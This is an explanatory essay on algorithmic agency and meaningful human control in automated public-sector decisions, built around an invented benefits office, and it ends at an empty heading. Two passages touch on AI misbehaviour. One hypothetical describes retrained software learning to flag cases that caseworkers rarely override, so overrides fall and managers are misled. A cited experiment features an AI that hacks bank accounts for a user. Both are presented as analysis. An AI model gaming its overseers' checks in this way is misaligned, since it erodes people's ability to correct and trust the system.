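# Algorithmic agency and human control: how to tell whether people still direct an automated decision process

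## What does it take for people to direct an automated decision process?

An automated decision process is a series of steps in which an institution uses software to make decisions about people, or to help its staff make them. Tax authorities use such processes to choose which returns to check, welfare agencies to pay benefits, employers to sort job applicants, and shops to set prices. People choose the objective and the data, and someone may review the result. Researchers in public administration, law, philosophy and computer science disagree about how much of the outcome those people still direct. Part of the dispute is about algorithmic agency, the capacity some of them attribute to an algorithm to shape outcomes in ways that its designers' and users' intentions do not fully explain. The rest is about human control, which means whether identified people can set the goals of the process,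 see what it does and change its results.

Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 applications. An algorithm flags 200 of them for investigation, and a caseworker formally makes each final decision. How much the caseworker actually directs the process depends on what happens before they receive a file and after they finish with it.

### The chain from objective to retraining

The chain starts with an objective. The office's managers want to stop wrongful payments, but developers can only train a model on what somebody has recorded, such as whether past investigators found an error. A measurable target that stands in for what the institution wants is called a proxy objective. Managers and developers choose it, and the caseworker normally has no say. *The agency of algorithms*, a review of 63 publications on algorithms in the public sector, says that even the most autonomous machine-learning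 system has an objective function, a formal statement of what to search for, that a person designed into it.

The next element is the training data, which consist of old applications and their recorded outcomes. The office can choose which years and fields to include, but it often depends on other bodies for the facts. In the Dutch child-benefit system described in *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), the municipality registers a birth and passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. Agencies mostly accept such data without checking the content, and expect citizens to report mistakes.

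A learning algorithm uses training data to produce a model, a function that turns the facts of an application into a score. Developers choose the type of model and its settings but do not write the function. *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit's audit of Dutch central government, warns that people often cannot foresee what an algorithm will learn from data. It adds that outside suppliers provide many government algorithms, often own the data and mechanisms inside them, and may not want to disclose them. A government office in that position can cancel the contract but may be unable to inspect or alter the model.

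The software flags an application when its score is above a threshold that somebody has set. In the invented office, 200 of the 1,000 files score above it. The threshold may not reflect any judgment about fraud; perhaps the office has enough investigators for 200 files. A manager can move the threshold without retraining anything, so it is one of the easiest ways to change the process. It is also easy to overlook, because on the caseworker's screen a flag looks like a finding about the applicant.

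The flag is a recommendation, and whoever designs the screen decides whether it comes with the score, some reasons, a measure of confidence, or just a coloured mark. Flags also steer attention. A caseworker who looks closely at 200 flagged files will probably look less closely at the other 800, so a mistake among those is less likely to be found. Zouridis and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the taxation of small and medium-sized Dutch businesses, where software selects the returns that officials handle, but officials still use their own judgement on them.

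When making a decision, the caseworker can follow the recommendation or override it. Formal permission to override may make little difference in practice. For example, Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had the authority to change the category. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the obstacles to using that authority: heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidelines, and some local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides.

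When an applicant appeals, another person reviews the case and can change its outcome, but the model and the threshold stay the same unless someone reports the ruling to the people who maintain them. Even correcting a single case can be difficult. Zouridis and colleagues found that staff using the Dutch tax and child-benefit systems sometimes could not delete the data code for a decision the agency had withdrawn, and could only add a note that it was wrong.

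Finally, the office may retrain the model on newer files, including files that the model's flags helped produce. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from, and an early mistake can carry over into the retrained model. Managers decide whether to retrain, and developers choose the data. The caseworker acts at only one of the eight steps.

### What "self-learning" means

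The office's choices hold until the software changes. With fixed rules, that happens only when someone rewrites them. The Dutch child-benefit and income-tax systems, for example, apply formulas to data and involve no learning. Fixed rules can still be hard to inspect. Zouridis and colleagues report that decades of additions had made the decision rules in both systems virtually untraceable, even for the IT experts.

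A model trained once learns its rules from data and then applies the same function to every application. Under periodic retraining, the office uses a series of fixed models and can compare each new model with the old one before using it on applicants. Continuous learning removes that opportunity because the function may change from one application to the next. A manager who approved the model in January has not approved the version running in June. The office can still limit how far the model may change, or halt it when its outputs drift, but it has to build in those controls beforehand.

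Most talk of "self-learning" algorithms blurs these differences. Schermer, van Ham and Falkena (2020), in *Onvoorziene effecten van zelflerende algoritmen* ("Unforeseen effects of self-learning algorithms"), a study that followed a motion in the Dutch parliament, explain that a model learns in one phase and acts in another. Once in use, it processes new cases without changing itself. It tends to get worse over time as the world changes, which is called concept drift. To update it, the deployer takes it out of service, retrains it and puts it back. This is accurate for a model that an office trains and then installs, but Schermer and colleagues say it of all machine learning, which goes too far because some methods update a model after every observation.

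People call these systems "self-learning" partly because nobody wrote their rules, so they seem to have taught themselves, and partly because a model that its owner replaces every few months looks from outside like one that keeps learning. The term also has more than one official meaning. On its web page about the 2021 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit describes fully self-learning algorithms as "ones that implement policy without human intervention", which concerns who decides rather than whether the system learns. An endnote in the full report defines self-learning as the gradual discovery of new correlations in new data. A rule-based system that sends out fines by itself would meet only the first definition.

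The auditors found no fully self-learning algorithms in central government, only "learning" ones, but their survey is now old and covered only the algorithms that ministries chose to report. By October 2024 the audit office had counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, and nobody had properly assessed the dangers of about half of them, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The count does not show how many of these systems change while in use. Finding out whether a particular system is self-learning requires asking when its parameters last changed and who approved the change.

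### In, on and out of which loop?

People who design or regulate automated processes often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", a vocabulary common in debates about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) summarises the usage: a human in the loop is directly involved, a human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a human out of the loop is absent. DiNapoli cites a stricter definition from Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 described human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.

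The labels change meaning in office work. *The agency of algorithms* applies them to a tax authority. In its in-the-loop case, an algorithm only selects whom to audit. In its on-the-loop case, the algorithm also suggests what enforcement to apply, and officials decide whether to follow the suggestion. In its out-of-the-loop case, the algorithm decides both on its own. But if nothing happens in the second case until an official agrees, the Human Rights Watch definition would put that official in the loop. The caseworker in the benefits office, who receives flags and decides every application, is in the loop under both definitions.

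The larger problem with the phrase "human in the loop" is that a process contains more than one loop. *Principles into Practice*, a military ethics guide, points out that many people who use the phrase never specify which loop they mean. The Dutch auditors, for example, wrote that there is always a human in the loop, meaning that people take part in the algorithm's learning. Yet about a third of the algorithms that the ministries listed made decisions automatically, though the auditors judged that they did so only for simple administrative tasks with no effect on private citizens. People were in the training loop of those systems but not in the decision loop. The caseworker at the benefits office, by contrast, decides every case but has no part in training.

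A person on the loop may have too little time to intervene. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* objects that speed will often make a suitable intervention impossible. A supervisor watching 1,000 automatic decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than half a minute for each.

### How discretion moved to the designers

Terms like "human in the loop" focus on the person nearest the decision. Scholars of public administration have long asked instead who holds discretion, the room to judge how a rule applies to a case. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis traced how discretion moved within the Dutch student grant system.

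At first, officials who met or telephoned the students decided how much each would get. These officials were street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave some women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions, but automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for each assessment, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the remaining staff mostly typed in forms. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed,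 applicants enter their own data, software handles routine cases entirely, and officials get involved only when someone complains or objects.

System designers, legal staff and IT experts now exercise discretion when they decide how to define a vague term, which data to use and which agencies' systems to connect. Each choice applies to everyone at once. When designers turned the student-finance law into code, they interpreted the travel-expenses rules in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Their interpretation was built into the algorithm for the whole scheme, whereas a street-level official's unusual interpretation would have affected only that official's own students.

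Eighteen years later, Zouridis and colleagues added data analysts to the people who hold this kind of discretion, because analysts look for the patterns that mark a case as risky. They also reported evidence that discretion had not simply moved away from front-line officials. Some inspectors had kept room for judgement by behaving strategically, and in complex areas of law officials could still influence a result through the information they entered. Research by Jorna and Wagenaar in 2007 suggested that automation hides front-line discretion more than it moves it. Formal authority had not shifted either, because a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new application or link between systems. Zouridis and colleagues nevertheless thought that developers steered much of the work in practice, because developers proposed what managers then approved. That seems right, but a manager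 who regularly turns proposals down would be a counterexample, and Zouridis and colleagues call for more research on how managers and engineers deal with each other.

### Taking part, making a difference, serving a goal

The grants officer of the early 1980s took part in every decision but, by Bovens and Zouridis's account, changed few if any. Taking part in a decision does not establish that a person made a difference to it or that the result served goals people chose, though people often assume it establishes both when they argue about human control.

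It is easy to check that a person participated in a decision, because a signature or a log entry is enough. Checking whether the person made a difference requires a comparison with what would have happened if they had been absent, or if the algorithm had recommended something else. Counting how often the person agreed with the algorithm is not enough, because a caseworker who follows all 200 flags may have read each file and reached the same view, or may have deferred to the software, following the flags because it produced them. The EDPS argues that a process in which people defer this way is in effect automated, and some researchers call it "quasi-automation". The EDPS wants institutions to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. This is a sensible precaution, though it doesn't establish what happened in any particular office.

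A person can also affect a decision without serving a goal that anyone else has set. The head of the Dutch grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone able to afford a car could pay for their own education. He clearly controlled that decision, but it is doubtful that he was carrying out the purpose of the scheme. The EDPS excludes such cases by counting oversight as "effective" only if it has a positive impact on outcomes. This combines the question of whether people affect decisions with the question of whether they serve the intended goal, which makes it harder to tell which of the two an office has failed.

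An automated process can carry out people's goals even when nobody takes part in the individual decisions. In 2014, software made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions without an official's involvement. Legislators had chosen who should receive the money, and the software paid those people when the data and code were correct. Whether this counts as human control depends on the standard. One standard, meaningful human control, requires both that the system would respond to changes in the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that someone who understands the system can rightly answer for what it does (tracing). When a result serves nobody's chosen goal, there is also disagreement about whether the algorithm itself should be called an agent.

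The phrase "goals that people chose" also needs to specify which people. The student-finance software followed its designers' reading of the travel-expenses rules and, according to the court, misapplied the law. In the benefits office, the legislature may want every entitled person paid, the managers may want fewer wrongful payments, and the model is fitted to whatever past investigators happened to record. The set-up shows that a caseworker takes part in 1,000 decisions, but not whether the 200 flags serve the office's purpose. To find that out, someone would first have to produce a statement of that purpose, preferably one that the managers wrote before the developers chose the training data.

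## Can an algorithm have agency?

If the benefits office's 200 flags turned out to serve nobody's purpose, some researchers would say the algorithm itself was shaping who gets investigated. Others would object that software only does what people set it up to do. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what agency requires. On a relational account, agency is found in how people respond to a technology. On a graded account, agency is a matter of degree and depends on how many agent-like features a system has. On a causal account, an agent is a system that would adapt if its actions had different consequences. On a deflationary account, only the people involved have agency. None of the four accounts requires a machine to be conscious.

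### Scripts that people follow

Scholars of technology have argued for decades that objects can direct behaviour without having minds. *The agency of algorithms*, by Peeters, takes this idea from three of them. Winner argued in 1980 that artefacts can have politics, either because somebody designed them to enforce a power relation or because certain uses follow from the technology itself. Latour's actor-network theory treats both people and things as actors, and locates their power to act in the relations between them. Akrich and Latour used the word "script" for the course of action that an object lays out for its users. For instance, a speed bump gets drivers to slow down even when no police officer is present.

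On this view, a flag on a caseworker's screen is also a script, and it can direct the caseworker even if the designers have provided an override button. Peeters identifies three design variables that determine how much room officials have to resist. The first is the level of automation. The second is whether the algorithm makes administrative decisions, such as who is eligible, or predictions, such as which applications are likely to contain errors. Predictions formally leave officials free to decide, but the statistics behind them are harder to check. Where software finds its own patterns, some discretion may pass from the designers to the algorithm, which goes beyond the shift that Bovens and Zouridis described. The third variable is organisational scope. Police and prosecutors, for example, share data in a fixed sequence with common definitions. In a looser network of agencies, nobody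 harmonises the definitions or reports mistakes back, so the office that decides may not know where its data came from.

Peeters also finds four sources of variation in how people deal with an algorithm once they have it:

- Bounded rationality, meaning the limits of people's understanding and attention. Even well-trained practitioners read a correlation in a risk score as a cause.
- Satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Following the output saves effort, and an official who departs from it may have to defend the decision.
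- Automation bias, which is excessive trust in a system because it seems scientific and neutral.
- Frontline work, which often pulls the other way. Canadian correctional workers sometimes overruled predictions and relied on their own expertise.

Much of this evidence comes from policing and criminal justice, and Peeters acknowledges that there were few empirical studies of other kinds of administration.

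*Soul of a new machine*, an article from 2021, applies the relational account to self-learning algorithms by tracing how data become policy advice. Software first sorts ambiguous facts into categories. It then relates the categories statistically and keeps whichever version of the model best fits known outcomes. The resulting recommendation rests on a heavily transformed picture of the world that the official receiving it usually cannot retrace. The machine "gains agency" when people act on its output, for example by refusing parole or by quarantining a farm during an outbreak of livestock disease. The article raises five concerns: the forced categories, biased training, people conforming to predictions and so making them look correct, the difficulty of making a model unlearn old data, and output that officials cannot follow. It is mostly about continuously changing systems, but officials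 can act on the output of a model trained once in the same way.

One objection is that this account finds agency nearly everywhere. Latour's examples include a hotel room key, and if keys and speed bumps have agency, saying that an algorithm has it tells us little. Actor-network theorists accept this breadth because they want to describe how things affect people, not to pick out a special class of things. *Soul of a new machine* offers a way to narrow the account by describing the machine's agency as having an impact on the world through workings that its operators can only partly see. This would exclude speed bumps, because drivers can see how they work.

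The relational account also needs evidence of deference, because flags that merely match a caseworker's own judgement have not directed anyone.

### Agency by degrees

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but decline to say where agency begins. Each characteristic has a counterpart in the benefits office.

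Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. A rule to investigate everyone whose income fell by half leaves nothing for the software to work out, whereas a model that learns to predict errors has to find the warning signs itself. Directness of impact is the degree to which the system affects the world without a person in between. Software that stops a payment acts more directly than software that flags a file. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective, as the flagging model does, unlike a database of applications. Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicting far ahead. A model that scores each file separately does no planning, but it would do some if it selected files this month to learn whom to investigate next month.

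Chan and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. A factory robot may run for long periods without an operator, but it does only what its makers intended. They use the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They wrote that the systems they were most worried about had not yet been widely deployed. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) has since used the same four characteristics to describe the risks of AI agents already in use. Some of these agents can cause harm directly, for example by hacking a website.

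A critic could reply that four characteristics do not add up to one quantity. Suppose one office has a complex learned model whose flags a person reviews, and another has a simple fixed rule that stops payments on its own. We cannot tell from the list which is more agentic. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, instead rates each system separately on eight dimensions, which keeps information that a total would lose. By Crook's rough estimates, video recommendation software trained to maximise watch time rates high on goal-directedness and on the coordination of its parts. It rates low to moderate on autonomy, because it acts only when a user prompts it, and very low on embodiment and on reflecting about its own goals. Crook argues that people recognise agents largely by bodies and self-started movement, so they can miss a system that lacks both but still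 works effectively against their interests.

But profiles do not help if people measure the same dimension differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, includes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari whose lowest level of purpose is for systems that only react and have no representation of a goal. The benefits office's model would probably belong at that level, since it does nothing until someone gives it a file. The same model is strongly goal-directed by Chan and colleagues' definition, because developers trained it towards a measurable target.

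### Adapting to consequences

The causal account tests for agency with an experiment rather than a list of criteria. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

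Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The probabilities of getting the cheese by choosing left and right swap. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choice depends on the consequences of choosing.

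To separate the mouse's goal from its means, the experimenter changes the setup so that getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in how slippery the ice is. This shows that its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese.

Whether a system passes the test for agency depends on whether one includes the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat fails the test because it keeps operating as before. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They consider the training process an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

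In a similar thought experiment, the benefits office reverses its procedure, paying flagged applicants at once and investigating everyone else. A model trained once would go on flagging the same files. A model retrained to predict errors would still give high scores to files that looked wrong, whatever the office then did with them. A system retrained to maximise the money saved, however, would learn to flag different people. The error-predicting training process might still count as an agent with respect to accurate prediction, since it would adapt if developers changed how they scored its predictions, but it would not be an agent with respect to the office's spending.

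Later researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. For example, suppose a mouse heads towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a random guess between two directions has ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero.

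MEG can disagree with the causal test. A frozen policy that always finds the cheese gets the maximum score, even though it would not adapt if the ice or the cheese changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions of the measurement. Calculating it also requires running different policies in the same environment, so an office with only a log of past flags could not compute it. Low scores are also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, so the study also looks for goal-related information inside the model.

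Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that goals have no natural level of detail. For example, it is hard to tell whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a certain margin. They also consider adding a second mouse to the maze. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and calculating it soon becomes impractical. A benefits office is similar, because caseworkers and applicants both react to the flags.

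Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any judgement about agency depends on choosing where the system ends, which causal variables to consider, and what counts as a meaningful goal or as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that temperature as its goal. Kenton and colleagues concede part of this, since their own procedure may label a variable differently when the modeller adds or removes other variables.

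I think this refutes the idea that a system simply is or is not an agent, but the test is still usable. Once an auditor defines the system as the trained model without its developers, and the outcome of interest as money saved, the experiment has a definite answer. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it. An auditor has less freedom, because someone who wants to know how next year's flags might change has a good reason to include retraining.

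### A cover for human choices

On the deflationary account, whether an algorithm has agency is the wrong question. Chan and colleagues cite Johnson and Verdicchio, who hold that designers control what computational artefacts do, and Leufer, who calls AI agency a myth that masks human agency. In the benefits office, people chose the proxy objective, the training data and the threshold, and a manager decided to use the model. A letter stating that "the algorithm selected your application" mentions none of these people. Organisations can benefit from such language. Peeters warns that they can hide their responsibility for individual decisions behind complexity, design flaws or missing data.

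*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments in which participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to get money for a user. In one version the user orders the hacking, and in another the user asks only for money and the system chooses the method. When the system chose the method, average blame for the user fell from 87 out of 100 to 50, while blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

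This only partly supports the deflationary worry. A user who orders a crime acts worse than one who asks for money, so participants may have been responding to the user's conduct rather than to talk of agency. The stories were also about bank hacking, and people may judge a public office differently. In another experiment, participants gave the developer a large causal role, which lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. Describing a system as choosing its own means therefore need not excuse its developers.

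The main objection to the deflationary account is that choosing an objective does not give people control over everything that follows from it, such as what a model learns from the data. Chan and colleagues add that people who rule out machine agency in advance will not notice when they are handing over their own. A deflationist can reply that deploying unpredictable software is itself a choice, and that people can be responsible for that choice without anyone calling the software an agent. Chan and colleagues agree that people are responsible, and compare them to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is also an agent.

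Keeping responsibility with people also leaves open which people are responsible. *Soul of a new machine* objects that an official who cannot retrace a recommendation cannot properly explain why they followed or ignored it, whatever the law says about accountability. Peeters cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated procedure they barely control goes wrong. The caseworker, who signs all 1,000 decisions, is an obvious candidate for that role. If the office says "people decided" but means only the caseworker, it hides the managers' and developers' choices as much as blaming the algorithm would.

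### Four verdicts on one office

The accounts lead to different conclusions when the office changes one thing at a time. In the table, the first two versions of the office use the same model, trained once, and differ only in what the caseworker does. In the last version, the office retrains its software every month to maximise the money saved, and the software stops payments by itself.

| Account | Caseworker defers to the flags | Caseworker judges every file independently | Software retrains monthly and stops payments |
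|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Agency, because the flags direct the caseworker | Little or none | Agency, because its output takes effect |
| Graded | Some: underspecified and goal-directed, but no planning | The same | More, because it acts directly |
| Causal | The model is not an agent | The model is not an agent | The retraining process is an agent; each frozen model is not |
| Deflationary | None: managers and developers made the choices | None | None: managers also chose to remove the caseworker |

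The relational and causal accounts lead to opposite conclusions about the deferring caseworker, and each is partly right. The flags do determine who gets investigated, and the model would carry on unchanged if flagging began to do harm. The graded account is hard to apply to this case because Chan and colleagues define directness of impact by the absence of human mediation, and it is unclear whether someone who approves every flag is mediating anything.

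### Does measuring control depend on the answer?

For the most part, an auditor can check how much control people have without deciding whether the software has agency. The auditor can ask a manager to change the objective and see whether the flags change, or find out whether the caseworker would have decided differently without a flag. Supporters of all four accounts of agency could accept the results and still disagree about what counts as agency.

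Agency and control also vary independently. An employer can control an employee, who is plainly an agent, by giving instructions and checking the work. A driver whose brakes have failed has lost control of the car, though the car is not an agent. Establishing whether the office's model has agency would therefore not establish whether people still direct it.

The accounts are still useful for deciding what to examine. An examiner using the relational account would look at the caseworker's behaviour, while one using the graded account would look at where developers left the method open. One using the deflationary account would identify who made each choice. The causal account matters most when a system can adapt to the controls. Kenton and colleagues discuss a case in which a person can override an agent's actions, and find that the agent's best decision rule generally depends on how the overrides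 work.

Suppose the benefits office kept its caseworkers but retrained the software each month to maximise savings, using data that included their overrides. The software could learn to flag applicants for whom caseworkers rarely override it, whether or not those were the right people to investigate. Overrides would fall, and managers might conclude that the recommendations had improved. An auditor would have to measure the caseworkers' influence again after each retraining, comparing which files were flagged as well as the number of overrides.

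## What standards say whether people are in control?

An auditor who has measured how much caseworkers influence the benefits office's decisions still needs a standard for whether that influence amounts to control. One candidate is meaningful human control. Philosophers developed its conditions, tracking and tracing, in response to the debate on autonomous weapons. Researchers on AI risk have a newer standard, under which people are in control when they can set goals and reliably achieve them. An office can meet either standard without meeting the other.

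### From free will to weapons

In the 2010s, campaigners and diplomats debated weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The campaign group Article 36 argued that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but policymakers and designers had no detailed account of what it required. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that keeping an operator involved was not enough, because operators often lack the information and time to make a real decision.

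*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from guidance control, a theory from the philosophy of free will that Fischer and Ravizza published in 1998. Under this theory, a person is morally responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it meets two requirements.

The mechanism must respond to reasons, which means it must lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently, and to act on it, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may fail this condition because they know they ought to go outside and help a person in the street but are unable to do it. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which means they have taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result. A brainwashed person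 may respond to reasons perfectly well but fails this second condition, because the reasons are someone else's.

Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. On this view, handing part of a decision to a machine does not by itself remove anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They therefore apply both requirements to the people and the machine together. Responding to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. They consider both conditions necessary for meaningful human control.

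### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This requires that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different, so getting the right result is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it had been false.

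Their example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A classifier that passed would recognise both animals against any background.

A machine with serious limitations can also meet the standard if people arrange its surroundings well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if planners gave automated vehicles their own lanes, closed to cyclists.

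Tracking concerns whether a machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons, which it can do even when nobody is operating the machine. This differs from the usual engineering idea of control. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, classic engineering theories emphasise the causal, operational link between a controller and a machine.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

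Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that can swerve a plane out of danger faster than a pilot can decide to. Pilots normally defer to the system but can override it, for instance when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding theirs. A pilot who knows the system's limits and knows they will have to answer for how they use it satisfies the tracing condition, even though the machine makes the split-second decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. If designers make that impossible, the responsibility may trace back to the designers.

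Tracing fails when no one person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. In one military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training.

An organisation cannot satisfy tracing just by naming someone to blame. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the automated Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018, and argues that simply declaring the safety driver responsible would not have been enough. The responsible person needs suitable training, and the system has to make it feasible for them to act. Otherwise there is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation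 in which no moral agent is responsible.

### A system that obeys the wrong person

Many people may have reasons that bear on a single system, and those reasons may conflict. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a scale of reasons that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio devised in 2019 for automated driving. Proximal reasons, such as a driver's reason for changing lanes, are close to the system's operation and concern how it carries out a task. Distal reasons concern why the system follows a certain strategy. They are more abstract, apply over a longer time, and often belong to designers, regulators or society. An automated car that breaks the speed limit because its passenger is late tracks a proximal reason but not society's distal reasons for having the limit.

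The same thing could happen in the benefits office. Suppose the caseworkers have a weekly quota and ask the software to list the quickest files to close first. It does, but the managers bought it to find the most costly errors, which tend to be in complicated files, and those are now at the bottom of the list. An auditor who asked only the caseworkers would hear that the software did whatever they told it.

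Software could also be under meaningful human control while the caseworkers had little control over their own work and the managers had more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, policymakers or legislators instead of the operator's, so software that ignored the quota and followed the managers' priorities could still meet their standard.

### Turning the conditions into a procedure

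Tracking and tracing do not tell a developer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four more practical properties. One of their scenarios is an employer who has job candidates record video interviews. Software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, having learned from interviews with current employees and those employees' annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software compiles the list of people who go through. Neither the employer nor the candidates get an explanation of the scores. Applied to this employer, the properties would require the following:

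- **An explicit moral operational design domain.** Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated car is able to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system ought to work. The employer would have to decide whether judging people by their faces is acceptable at all.
- **Appropriate and compatible representations.** People and software must represent the task in ways that fit together. If a recruiter thinks that a score measures willingness to learn, and it really reflects a way of speaking that past managers liked, their representations do not fit.
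- **Responsibility that matches ability and authority.** A recruiter who cannot find out why a candidate scored badly should not carry the blame for the rejection.
- **Explicit links between the software's actions and responsible people.** It should be possible to follow a rejection back to whoever chose the pass mark, and that person should know that they are answerable for it.

These four properties are useful for finding faults in a design. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at them by brainstorming across several disciplines and grouping the ideas, so the list is not evidence that a system with all four would stay under human control.

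Calvert adds a method for mapping who can influence a system. He reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived nine principles. Three of them are tracking, tracing and the proximal–distal distinction. The other six are to define the whole system and its parts, use the standard to evaluate systems as well as design them, plan how the system will be updated, involve a broad range of stakeholders, divide work clearly between people and machines, and build in redundancy (backups in case something fails). Calvert notes that earlier theory of meaningful human control did not include redundancy.

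The framework has three levels. In the benefits office, the level closest to the technology would contain the software, the caseworkers who use it and anyone supervising remotely. The next would contain the developers, the people who train staff, and the applicants and surroundings that the system deals with. The outermost would contain government, regulators and society. Someone applying the framework first identifies these parts, then examines the people and machines close to the operation, the more distant people who can change it, the chain of control that tracing requires, and how human reasons enter the design. Calvert says the framework captures tracking less easily than tracing, because people must first define and validate the reasons for each system.

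Calvert also distinguishes two ways a system changes. Explicit distal updating is a deliberate decision by someone such as a developer or regulator, for example to change the software or retrain staff. Implicit proximal updating is learning from experience, by a user or a machine. This distinction would help the office separate changes that somebody approved from those that accumulated without approval. However, Calvert describes both mainly as ways to improve control, which is too optimistic about machine learning, given the risk of feedback loops.

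### Setting goals and getting them

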